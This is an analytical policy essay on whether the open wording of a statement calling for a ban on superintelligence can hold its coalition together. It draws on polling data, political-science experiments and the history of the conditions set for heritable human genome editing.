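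News reports emphasized that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice had both signed the Statement. Dwidar's result suggests that, at least when lobbying an agency, a mixture of scientists, clergy and retired officers would help more than a mixture of parties. Bipartisanship might still help inside the coalition. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition with members from both parties if they see this as a sign that it will win.

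The number of signatures probably matters less than getting members of Congress involved. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns aimed at US agencies, found little evidence that they make lobbying more successful, but coalitions did better when they got more members of Congress involved. On that evidence, the signature of Representative Don Beyer helps the coalition more than several thousand signatures from the public.

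None of this research measures wording. Lorenz's coalitions supported bills that set out in legal detail what would change, so very different groups can evidently unite behind a precise text. The studies therefore support open wording only if a precise version of the Statement would have attracted a narrower range of signatories. That is likely, because many signatories had reservations even about the open version.

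The direction of cause is also uncertain in Lorenz's data. Interest groups may have backed some bills because they already expected them to pass.

### Experiments with vague candidates

*The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) tested how vague wording affects voters' choices. In August 2007, the researchers surveyed 1,001 American adults online about government services such as health and education. Each person chose one of seven positions, from a large increase in services to a large decrease, and then chose between two candidates. One candidate took an exact position. The other was vague and might say only that the government should increase services, without saying how much. Half the participants saw candidates identified by letters, and half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

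This resembles the Statement's vagueness, since the candidate is clear about the direction and silent about the amount.

To isolate the effect of vagueness, Tomz and Van Houweling later offered people the same choice again but replaced the vague candidate with one who stood exactly in the middle of the vague range. In 482 comparisons with candidates identified by letters, being vague gained a candidate 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. In 429 comparisons with party labels, it gained 2.1 points.

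Most of the gain from vagueness came from voters in the candidate's own party. In 114 comparisons, the vague candidate belonged to the voter's own party. In 14 of these, the voter had preferred the other party's candidate when both were precise. Seven of those 14 voters switched to their own party's candidate when that candidate was vague, while only one of the other 100 switched away. Vagueness had no net effect on voters from the opposing party, attracting four and putting off four.

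Wishful thinking seems to explain this. When people guessed where their own party's vague candidate stood, they put the candidate about a third of a step closer to themselves than the middle of the range. They didn't do this for candidates without party labels.

The same habit could hurt a coalition later. A Democrat who wants a large increase in services and one who wants a small increase may each believe the vague candidate privately agrees with them, and at least one of them is wrong. If signatories read the Statement this way, some of its support depends on a misunderstanding that will last only until someone has to choose between a temporary and a permanent ban. The experiment could not show what happens then, because its candidates never took office.

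In the same study, when candidates had no party labels, people who were extremely sure of their own position were about nine points less likely to choose a vague candidate, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Organisers and donors tend to be surer of their positions than the public, so an open text may appeal less to them than to the people who sign it.

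Tomz and Van Houweling warn against applying their results to other types of vagueness, and a later experiment was less encouraging. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas tested the effect of Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care during the 2020 presidential campaign. The vagueness gave her little or no advantage over two of her main Democratic rivals, and with some participants it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren. Harris was a real politician whom people could suspect of dodging the question, and the Statement's organisers could face the same suspicion if they kept refusing to say whether the ban should end.

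People can also state a preference without giving anything up. *Choice vs. Action* (Krupnikov and Ryan, 2017) treats choosing an ambiguous candidate and giving something up to vote as separate decisions. Defending a ban for 20 years would take far more money and patience than signing the Statement, which takes a minute.

### What each view predicts

These studies measure whether a committee takes up a bill, an agency changes a rule or a voter picks a candidate. They provide some evidence about a coalition's chances of winning a ban, but almost none about whether it would hold together afterwards. Historical evidence is better for that second question, on which the two views lead to different predictions.

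| What to look for | If open wording strengthens a coalition | If open wording weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| People who would have refused a firmer text | They join, and stay when somebody drafts a law | They join, and leave when somebody drafts a law |
| Disputes about what the conditions mean | Members settle them before anyone claims to have met the conditions | They break out once somebody makes that claim |
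| Offers from opponents | Both wings accept or both refuse | One wing accepts, and opponents quote the original text in support |
| Changes of government | New governments keep the ban while the conditions are unmet | The ban lasts only while its strongest supporters hold power |
| Relations after a decision to lift or keep the ban | Former allies still work together on other things | They accuse each other of bad faith and set up rival groups |

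If the coalition split, the statement's open wording would not necessarily be the cause, because movements with precise demands also split over money, tactics and personalities. The cause would depend on what the members were arguing about. If each side cited the same sentence against the other, the wording probably contributed.

A long period without disputes also doesn't prove much if the conditions were never close to being met, because nobody had to decide what the conditions meant. The most useful cases are those where somebody announced that the conditions had been met and the members had to say whether they agreed.

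## Who could say that the two conditions have been met

Supporters of a temporary ban and of a permanent one can stay allies until somebody credibly announces that superintelligence has both scientific consensus and public buy-in. Nobody could do so today. Surveys suggest that neither condition is close to being met, and the Statement is as vague about both as geneticists were about the "broad societal consensus" they required for heritable genome editing.

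### What scientists would have to agree on

The first condition is that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", which is a forecast about people as well as machines. Suppose researchers are 95% sure that a design is safe if laboratories follow it exactly, 90% sure that every laboratory will do so, and 90% sure that nobody will steal the system and misuse it. If these are independent, their confidence that superintelligence will be built safely is:

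0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 77%

They could honestly say that it can be done safely, and still see nearly a one-in-four chance that it won't be.

AI researchers are experts on a system's design, though a ban would limit how much of it they could test. They know less about how a company behaves when a rival is ahead, or how well it can keep out foreign spies. A panel judging the Statement's actual wording would also need inspectors and security specialists. It would have to forecast how well laboratories will obey the safety rules, so governments would need to write those rules before consulting it.

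Many of the people who know most about these systems work for companies that want to sell them. Excluding them would discard much of the relevant knowledge, but counting them would let a company add favourable votes by hiring. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report of the poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, gives a hint of how much this choice could matter. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development. This group was probably small, and an even larger share of it supported heavily regulated development, so some respondents must have supported both.

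"Broad" consensus presumably means more than a bare majority, but the word doesn't imply any particular share. If it meant 90%, just over a tenth of researchers could keep the ban in place.

### How other bodies reach a verdict

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its authors assess the published research rather than poll climate scientists, and governments then approve the summary line by line. In the panel's reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. In 2001 the panel said that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the recent warming. It moved to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate "unequivocal".

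A similar panel on superintelligence could report how confident scientists were as well as how many agreed. But the IPCC took 20 years to reach its firmest wording about something that was already happening and could be measured. Its scale is also too coarse. The strongest term, "virtually certain", means a probability of at least 99%, so a superintelligence judged "virtually certain" to be safe could still have a 1% chance of killing everyone, which is 82 million expected deaths.

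Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve a medicine without consensus. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration asked 11 outside advisers whether one trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab could serve as the primary evidence that it worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain, but the agency approved the drug the following June.

If governments gave a regulator of this kind the power to lift the ban, as Max Tegmark's comparison with medicines suggests, the regulator could approve a superintelligence that most scientists thought unsafe. That decision might be legal, but it wouldn't meet the Statement's first condition.

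### What AI researchers think now

The best available figures are old. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of human control. The question was about advanced AI in general, so researchers might consider a particular design less dangerous.

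Even on the most favourable figure, at most 62% of researchers put the risk below 10%. No aviation or nuclear regulator would accept a risk of disaster anywhere near 10%, so researchers fell well short of a consensus that the risk meets even a very lax standard.

More recent evidence comes from individuals. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thought the risk from present models was low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Both were responding to a colleague's public resignation from Anthropic, and people who speak up after such an event are not a fair sample. But a company would struggle to announce a consensus while its own safety staff were saying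 this.

### The 2025 poll

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It weighted the answers to match the population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points.

Respondents read a text that described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the Statement's definition. Its examples included inventing new technologies, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. Respondents also read that many researchers thought such systems could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, meaning autonomous systems as good as skilled professionals. The text ended with supporters' promises of "enormous benefits" and critics' warnings of "extreme risks". Respondents also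 rated reasons for and against developing each kind of AI.

Their views on whether anyone should build it were as follows:

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous", in the pollster's grouping | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |
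| Remainder, presumably unsure | 4% | 4% |

The pollster's summary confirms Transformer's breakdown of the 64%, which includes the 30% who answered "never". Hardin did not mention this group in the press release, which presented all 64% as wanting scientific agreement on safety first. Roussel and colleagues, including the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, did not mention it either.

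In the same release, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which doesn't follow from the poll. Only 5% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and Tegmark seems to have counted everybody else as opposed to a race. But the rest included about 11% who would leave it to normal business processes, 16% whom the pollster called ambiguous, and 4% who were probably unsure. The release also describes the 5% as supporters of the status quo, although "normal business processes" arguably better describes how companies develop AI now. A fair summary is that about two thirds opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions and 5% wanted it as fast as possible.

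In an independent Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, 9% put speed first, and 11% were unsure. Tegmark's method would add the unsure to the 80% and report 91% against speed.

The 73% who supported robust regulation were answering a separate question, about "slow, heavily regulated" development. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 12% opposed this approach. In another question, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. It is a coincidence that this figure is also 64%. At least 37% of respondents must have supported both the pause and slow development, which means that many people were willing to accept either.

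Among respondents who scored high on a quiz about current AI capabilities, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low. Teaching people about AI might therefore not increase support for building it. But 67% of all respondents expected somebody to build superhuman AI anyway, so if a future poll finds less opposition, some of the change may be due to resignation.

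### Polls from 2026

Most later polls have not distinguished "never" from "not yet". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters in late September, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. This doesn't show that opposition has fallen from 64%, because the firm asked a different question of a different population. The survey also doesn't show how many of the 58% would accept superintelligence later.

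Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, which combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams reported 68% in favour and 25% against. Respondents had to accept or reject both measures together, so the 68% doesn't measure support for the permanent ban alone.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found the same month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Both surveys were about AI in general, and someone who wants slower progress on ordinary AI may still want a permanent ban on superintelligence.

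The most informative poll is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. In it, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Supporters of a temporary ban and supporters of a permanent one could both agree with that statement.

The institute also asked people to choose between policies. One was a temporary ban on any system more powerful than today's, which would end when research proved such systems safe. People preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban was therefore three times as high when the alternative was no regulation. The ban covered far more than superintelligence, but the result suggests how people could manipulate a test of public buy-in. A company might get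 the majority it wanted by asking voters to choose between superintelligence under strict standards and a total ban, while its opponents might get theirs by asking about superintelligence with no rules.

### How large a "never" minority could block

Let n be the share of the public who would oppose superintelligence whatever anyone proved, and t the share of support that counts as "strong". Even if everyone else came round, support could not rise above 1 − n, so the threshold is out of reach when:

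n > 1 − t

The table applies this to several possible thresholds. The last two columns show what share of the remaining public would have to support superintelligence if the firm opponents made up 30% or 20% of the population.

| Support needed | Firm opposition that blocks it | Share of the rest needed if n = 30% | Share of the rest needed if n = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 50% | 71% | 63% |
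| 60% | Over 40% | 86% | 75% |
| Two thirds | Over 33% | 95% | 83% |
| 75% | Over 25% | Impossible | 94% |
| 80% | Over 20% | Impossible | 100% |

If all the 30% who answered "never" in 2025 meant it, support could reach at most 70%, which is enough for a simple majority but not for a 75% threshold. A two-thirds threshold would require almost everyone else to agree. If 4% of the public also stayed unsure for good, support could reach only 66%, just short of two thirds.

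Some of the 30% would probably change their minds. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centres fell by a third, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative came with safety rules. If a third of the "never" group also changed their minds, 20% would remain. Data centres matter much less than superintelligence, though, so more than 20% could remain.

Firm opponents may also be more likely to vote. If they were 30% of the electorate and 80% of them voted, compared with 60% of everyone else, they would cast 36% of the votes and could block a two-thirds threshold by themselves.

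Proof of safety may not persuade even people who did not rule out superintelligence permanently. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that most people would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. It also found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. A safe superintelligence would not remove that worry.

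### Polls, referendums, parliaments and assemblies

A poll is cheap and easy to repeat, so a government could require, say, two-thirds support in every quarterly poll for two years, which would at least rule out a brief surge of enthusiasm. But polls are poor at showing how strongly people feel. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that many Americans hate AI with a passion that multiple-choice answers capture poorly, though this is based on written comments that the researchers had not formally coded. If it is right, a poll could show 60% in favour even if most supporters were lukewarm and the opponents were furious, and not everyone would call that strong buy-in.

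A referendum gives a definite result on a definite day. Ireland used one in 2018 to lift its constitutional ban on abortion, with 66.4% voting in favour. The press called the result a landslide, but it would have narrowly missed a two-thirds threshold. Turnout was about 64%, so only 43% of registered voters voted for the change. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, has never held a national referendum.

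Before the Irish vote, a citizens' assembly of 99 people chosen at random spent months hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, and recommended the change. An assembly lets people learn about a subject before they judge it, though 99 people can't give consent on behalf of millions. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland also informs people before asking their views, but uses larger samples. In the summer of 2025 it surveyed 1,202 adults on five proposals for regulating AI. They were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals.

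A parliament has the power to repeal the ban, but its vote is weak evidence of what the public wants. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. President Trump had nevertheless resisted a slowdown, and 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI. An elected government could well lift a ban that most citizens wanted to keep.

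An assembly followed by a referendum, with parliament acting on the result, would be the hardest of these to dismiss. It would also be slow, and companies waiting to build superintelligence would press for something quicker.

### Whether one country can consent for others

Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a "public cost", because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the developer's rivals as much as the developer. If Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, voted to allow superintelligence, they would be accepting that risk for everyone else, most of whom would not have been consulted.

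If one country's approval is enough to lift the ban, the most eager country decides for everyone. If every country has to approve, the ban could become permanent in practice, because at least one of nearly 200 countries may well never agree.

A worldwide majority would fall in between. But China and India together have about 35% of the world's people, and polls are hard to trust in countries where people can't safely criticise the government.

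### Who would be believed

AI companies would be the worst placed to announce that the conditions had been met. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above the companies. An international panel would therefore be the most likely to be believed about safety, although one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on it. No equivalent body exists for judging public buy-in.

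The first claim that both conditions have been met will probably rest on partial evidence. A company might publish a survey of engineers and a favourable American poll, and say that these satisfy the Statement. Supporters of a temporary ban would have to decide whether the evidence was good enough. Supporters of a permanent ban would have strong reason to insist on the strictest measure available, such as a 90% consensus or the approval of every country, and they could do so without admitting that no measure would satisfy them.

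## Heritable genome editing, where a ban had the same two conditions

The closest precedent for the Statement's wording comes from genetics. In December 2015 a committee of 12 experts said it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". Three years later, a successor committee with five of the same members left out the condition about consensus.

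Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. Somatic editing changes the DNA of other cells, such as a patient's blood cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change.

### Two warnings in March 2015

CRISPR-Cas9 is a gene-editing method simple enough for almost any molecular biologist to use. In early 2015, amid rumours that somebody had tried gene editing on human embryos, two groups of scientists published warnings a week apart.

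In *Don't edit the human germ line*, Lanphier, Urnov and colleagues (2015) asked scientists to agree not to modify human reproductive cells, and suggested a voluntary moratorium. They objected even to laboratory research on embryos. They all worked on somatic editing, and said they feared that a public outcry over edited embryos would hold back their own treatments. They couldn't imagine a case where editing an embryo would help more than existing methods, such as screening embryos during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). But if a "truly compelling case" ever arose, they wanted an open discussion about what to do.

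The other group had met in Napa, California, that January. In *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering*, Baltimore, Berg and colleagues (2015) wanted scientists to "strongly discourage" clinical use while society discussed it, but to continue laboratory research. The paper's 18 authors included Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, and David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate in medicine. They hoped the delay would help people find "pathways to responsible uses of this technology, if any".

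Both articles took a "not yet" position, though phrases like "if any" left room for "never". Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu, in *Germ-line editing*, called the reasoning of Lanphier's group "seriously flawed", because IVF also had unpredictable effects on future generations when doctors introduced it. By contrast, Pollack (2015), in *Eugenics Lurk in the Shadow of CRISPR*, complained about the "modesty" of the Napa group's response to such a large problem.

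### The two conditions

The American, British and Chinese science academies held an international summit in Washington that December. Baltimore chaired its organising committee and Doudna was a member. The committee concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to proceed with any clinical use of germline (heritable) editing "unless and until" two conditions were met: the "relevant safety and efficacy issues" had been resolved, and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application" (National Academies, *On Human Gene Editing*, 2015).

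The 2015 text required societal consensus, which sounds harder to get than the public buy-in required by the Statement, but only on one proposed use at a time. A society could therefore approve editing for a fatal childhood disease and still reject it for height.

The committee said that clinical use "should be revisited on a regular basis" as knowledge advanced and views changed. This suggests that it expected change, although by writing "unless" it avoided promising any. It left regulation to each nation and did not say whether the consensus had to be national or global.

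Better technique would not remove the objection of those who opposed heritable editing permanently. In Europe they could point to the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine that about 30 countries have ratified. Its Article 13 allows changes to a person's genome only if the aim is not to change the genomes of descendants, and it sets no condition for lifting this restriction. A UNESCO declaration from the same year listed germline interventions among practices that could be contrary to human dignity. Other opponents feared a return of eugenics, the attempt to breed "better" people.

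Such an opponent had good reason to like the consensus condition, because a society with many such opponents has no broad consensus. Even so, the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, called the summit's conclusion "inconclusive" in its article *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*.

### From consensus to participation

In 2017 the US National Academies recommended permitting clinical trials of heritable editing to prevent severe single-gene diseases, within a strong regulatory framework, according to *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that their report called for neither a moratorium nor a prohibition. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded in July 2018 that heritable editing could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances.

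These reports still recommended involving the public, but in a different way. They and similar publications called for "extensive and inclusive public participation" before and during clinical use. The American Society of Human Genetics asked for "a transparent public process to solicit and incorporate stakeholder input".

Participation is much easier to achieve than consensus. If a health ministry held 40 public hearings and four fifths of the speakers objected, it could truthfully claim extensive public participation but not consensus.

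*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* describes a related change that the German Ethics Council noticed. Experts seemed to have moved from calling heritable editing "impermissible as long as" its risks were undetermined to calling it "permissible if" they had been accurately determined. The earlier phrase makes knowledge of the risks a necessary condition for editing, while the later one makes it sufficient. People make the same slip when they paraphrase the Statement with "until", but here it affected the substance of expert advice. The later phrase also includes no condition about the public.

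### The births and the second summit

In November 2018, as scientists gathered in Hong Kong for a second summit, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

The summit's organising committee, again with Baltimore in the chair, called He's work irresponsible, citing faults that included a weak medical reason, a poor study design and secrecy. But the committee's position had moved towards clinical use. According to the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), heritable editing "could become acceptable" if researchers dealt with the risks and met further criteria, including independent oversight, a compelling medical need and long-term follow-up. The only criterion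 about society at large was "attention to societal effects".

The committee also thought it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials, meaning the steps from laboratory work to patients. Its summary of the 2015 statement includes the word "irresponsible" but omits both conditions. The committee expected public acceptability to vary between countries, and policies to vary with it.

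It was a strange week to drop the condition that the public agree. Perhaps the committee thought that scientists who could see a legal route would be less tempted to act in secret, as He Jiankui had. But a regulator can pay attention to societal effects and still approve something that most of society opposes.

### The 2019 call for a moratorium

The protest came four months later, partly from people who had helped write the 2015 text. In *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, Lander, Baylis and colleagues (2019) wrote that the 2015 conditions "should have been understood" to mean that nobody should proceed yet. They noted that some commentators had read the 2017 report and the 2018 summit statement as weakening the requirement for consensus. The 2015 committee had also asked for a mechanism for international discussion, but nobody had created one.

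They proposed that governments pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a nation could permit a particular use if it:

- gave public notice, perhaps for two years, and consulted other countries
- judged, after an open evaluation, that the use was justified
- found "broad societal consensus in the nation", both on editing the germline at all and on the proposed use

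If governments had adopted this in March 2019, the earliest approvals would have come in about March 2026.

Unlike the 2015 committee, Lander's group tried to explain what consensus meant. The group said it was neither unanimity nor a simple majority, and that national authorities would judge it as they judge public opinion on other difficult issues. This definition is still loose, since both 55% and 95% support could qualify, and it lets a government that wants to proceed decide whether there is consensus. But the group did specify who would decide, whereas the Statement does not.

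They considered a treaty with a clause for lifting a ban too rigid and rejected it. An earlier UNESCO effort to ban human cloning by treaty had failed, partly because countries could not agree on cloning for medical treatment. No group of governments adopted the voluntary pledge either.

The 2019 call's signatories wrote that a "global moratorium" did not mean a permanent ban, but that any nation could "continue the moratorium indefinitely or implement a permanent ban". The Statement also allows both outcomes, but not explicitly. Permanent opponents of heritable editing did not seem to mind that the 2019 call was explicit about this. In *Proposed Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing is a Welcome First Step*, Marcy Darnovsky, who ran the Center for Genetics and Society, called the proposal a "much-needed first step". The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* reports that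 the US National Institutes of Health also supported it.

So a text can attract both people who want a temporary ban and people who want a permanent one, while stating plainly that they disagree. But welcoming a proposal takes less commitment than signing it, and the moratorium left every country free to choose. A worldwide ban on superintelligence could not allow that freedom if one country's mistake could kill people everywhere.

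Heritable editing was also easy to postpone. Most couples who know they carry a severe genetic disease can already have a healthy child through IVF and embryo screening. Lander's group identified only a tiny number who could not, because all their embryos would inherit the disease. Johnnie Moore and Yuval Noah Harari similarly say that superintelligence is unnecessary, but there might be far more patients whom narrower AI tools could not cure than there are couples whom screening cannot help.

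### Dialogue, and a protest from Geneva

In January 2020, 21 bioethicists, lawyers, scientists and campaigners made a broader protest in the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Andorno, Baylis and colleagues, 2020). They called for a "course correction" and for "robust, global public engagement and meaningful deliberation", and wanted social consequences at the centre of the debate. Darnovsky, one of the 21, warned of "a new form of eugenics, even a genetic caste system" in *International Group Calls for Course Correction on Heritable Genome Editing*.

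The Center for Genetics and Society developed the complaint that March in *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* (2020). It said that an earlier consensus against heritable changes "has collapsed" and that experts were now mostly drawing a roadmap for going ahead. The summit committee's 2015 condition was that society must agree before editing could start, but the Center said that people had already agreed it should not.

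The academies did not adopt the correction. The international commission they had set up after the births reported that September. The Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively* (2020) describes a firm safety condition, that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until precise changes can be made reliably and without causing unwanted ones. No technique had met it. The commission also wanted "extensive societal dialogue" before any country decided, which could end without agreement.

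Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, also called for consensus, but among a different group. They thought neither a moratorium nor ordinary law would work, and proposed an "informed adaptive consensus" among researchers, clinicians and others directly involved in the field.

A third summit, in London in March 2023, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". Its organisers said safety standards had not been met and governance was not in place. They called public discussion important for deciding whether anyone should use the technology, but did not require it to end in consensus.

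### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium. One was the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which Edward Lanphier chaired when he wrote his 2015 warning. The Alliance still wanted to protect somatic treatments. Its *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says the world lacks the "ethical consensus" to move forward responsibly. It also asks governments to strengthen their bans, and institutions to deny funding and academic credit to researchers who ignore them.

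Here the lack of consensus is a reason to start the moratorium, which ends on a set date. Six months later, the same organisations gave conditions. *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), from the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), says editing must stay "off-limits" until there is robust governance, compelling medical justification and proof of safety over several generations, but it doesn't list consensus as a condition.

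The moratorium's end date could easily conflict with its conditions. ISCT wants safety data from several generations of monkeys or other primates. Rhesus macaques take about four years to reach breeding age, so following three generations to adulthood would take at least 12 years, and a ten-year moratorium would expire before the experiment finished. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, partly avoid this conflict by calling for "at least" ten years. They also bring back the concern for public involvement, complaining that there has been too little inclusive dialogue.

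### Companies that want to go ahead

Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, was the first to announce a company that would try to make gene-edited babies. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". KQED reports that a Wall Street Journal investigation found a handful of startups in the San Francisco Bay Area working towards edited embryos. NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* reports that one company, Preventive, says it does only preclinical research.

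By March 2026 Tie had a new company, Origin Genomics. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) reports that she hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws to get round the federal restrictions. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, writes that the company aims to prove that the benefits of its technology outweigh the risks.

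That would address the safety condition from 2015 but not the one about public consensus. Tie could defend this by pointing out that the academies stopped asking for consensus in 2018. She would still have to deal with the criteria they kept, such as a compelling medical need.

The safety condition is also some way from being met. In June 2026 a laboratory at Columbia University reported base editing, a gentler form of CRISPR, in human embryos. Most of the edited embryos were mosaics, with different DNA in different cells, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, found the work exciting and called for a temporary moratorium.

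Saha, a scientist, told Scientific American that "the real safety involves the birth and long-term follow-up of the child". Lanphier and colleagues had made a similar point in 2015. Dean Ball objects to the Statement on similar grounds, since in both fields the final test of safety is the act that the ban forbids. Geneticists can at least learn a good deal by studying monkeys first.

### An American ban that lasts a year at a time

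The United States has no permanent law against heritable editing. Since the end of 2015, Congress has instead used a rider, a short clause in the annual spending bill, to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve embryos with heritable changes. Nobody can legally run such a trial without the agency's permission.

In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the rider, but two weeks later the full committee restored it with support from both parties, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?* describes. The House passed it again on 4 June 2026, in its spending bill for fiscal 2027, although some observers had told NPR that the Trump administration might loosen the rules. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the rider may be a step towards tighter limits, but the restriction is more than ten years old. Clinical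 use also remains illegal in Britain. The University of Cambridge said in 2026 that it would first need safety testing and "broad public debate and support".

The rider mentions neither safety nor consensus. A member of Congress who wants a permanent ban and one who wants to wait for better science can both vote to renew the ban for another year, and neither has to say when it should end. This approach has worked for longer than any of the scientists' formulas, although a few legislators could end the ban by leaving the clause out.

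### Who controlled the word "consensus"

The table shows how the requirement changed.

| Text | What it asked of the public | Compared with 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit | "Broad societal consensus" | The original |
| 2017 US report | Participation | Weakened |
| 2018 summit | "Attention to societal effects" | Dropped |
| Lander and colleagues, 2019 | Consensus "in the nation" | Kept, but country by country |
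| Geneva Statement, 2020 | Engagement and deliberation | A larger public role, but no test of agreement |
| 2020 commission | "Extensive societal dialogue" | Weakened |
| 2023 summit | Discussion | Weakened |
| Therapy societies, May 2025 | Notes that "ethical consensus" is missing | Kept as a reason, not as a condition |
| Therapy societies, November 2025 | Nothing specific | Dropped |

Nobody claimed in these texts that society had reached a consensus. Most of the texts dropped the condition although it had not been met, usually without arguing against it. The academies chose the committees that ran the summits, and those committees decided what to ask of the public. Lander and colleagues wrote that such decisions must not belong to scientists and doctors alone. Six years later, *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), from the organisers of another international summit, still asked people to set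 aside a "science-and-technology first approach".

Every summit and the 2020 commission kept the safety condition, but not all of them kept the consensus condition, probably because scientists know how to test for unwanted mutations and had no agreed way to test for consensus. The Statement's condition of public buy-in could be neglected in the same way.

The first split was among people who all still said "not yet". Of the 12 people on the 2015 committee, five (Baltimore, Doudna, George Daley, Robin Lovell-Badge and Duanqing Pei) sat on the 2018 committee that dropped the consensus condition. Four others (Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Paul Berg and Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker) signed the 2019 call to restore it. Nobody did both, though all nine had agreed to the same sentence in 2015.

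Permanent opponents of heritable editing, such as Darnovsky, were then closer to Lander's group than to the academies. Three of the group's 18 signatories, Baylis, Catherine Bourgain and Jing-Bao Nie, signed the Geneva Statement with her ten months later.

The break came between November 2018 and January 2020, when neither condition was close to being met. The academies' decision to start planning for clinical trials caused it. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence might therefore split well before anybody announces a safe design, for example when a government funds a programme to develop one. Yoshua Bengio could see such a programme as progress towards the first condition, while someone who wants a permanent ban could see it as preparation for breaking the ban.

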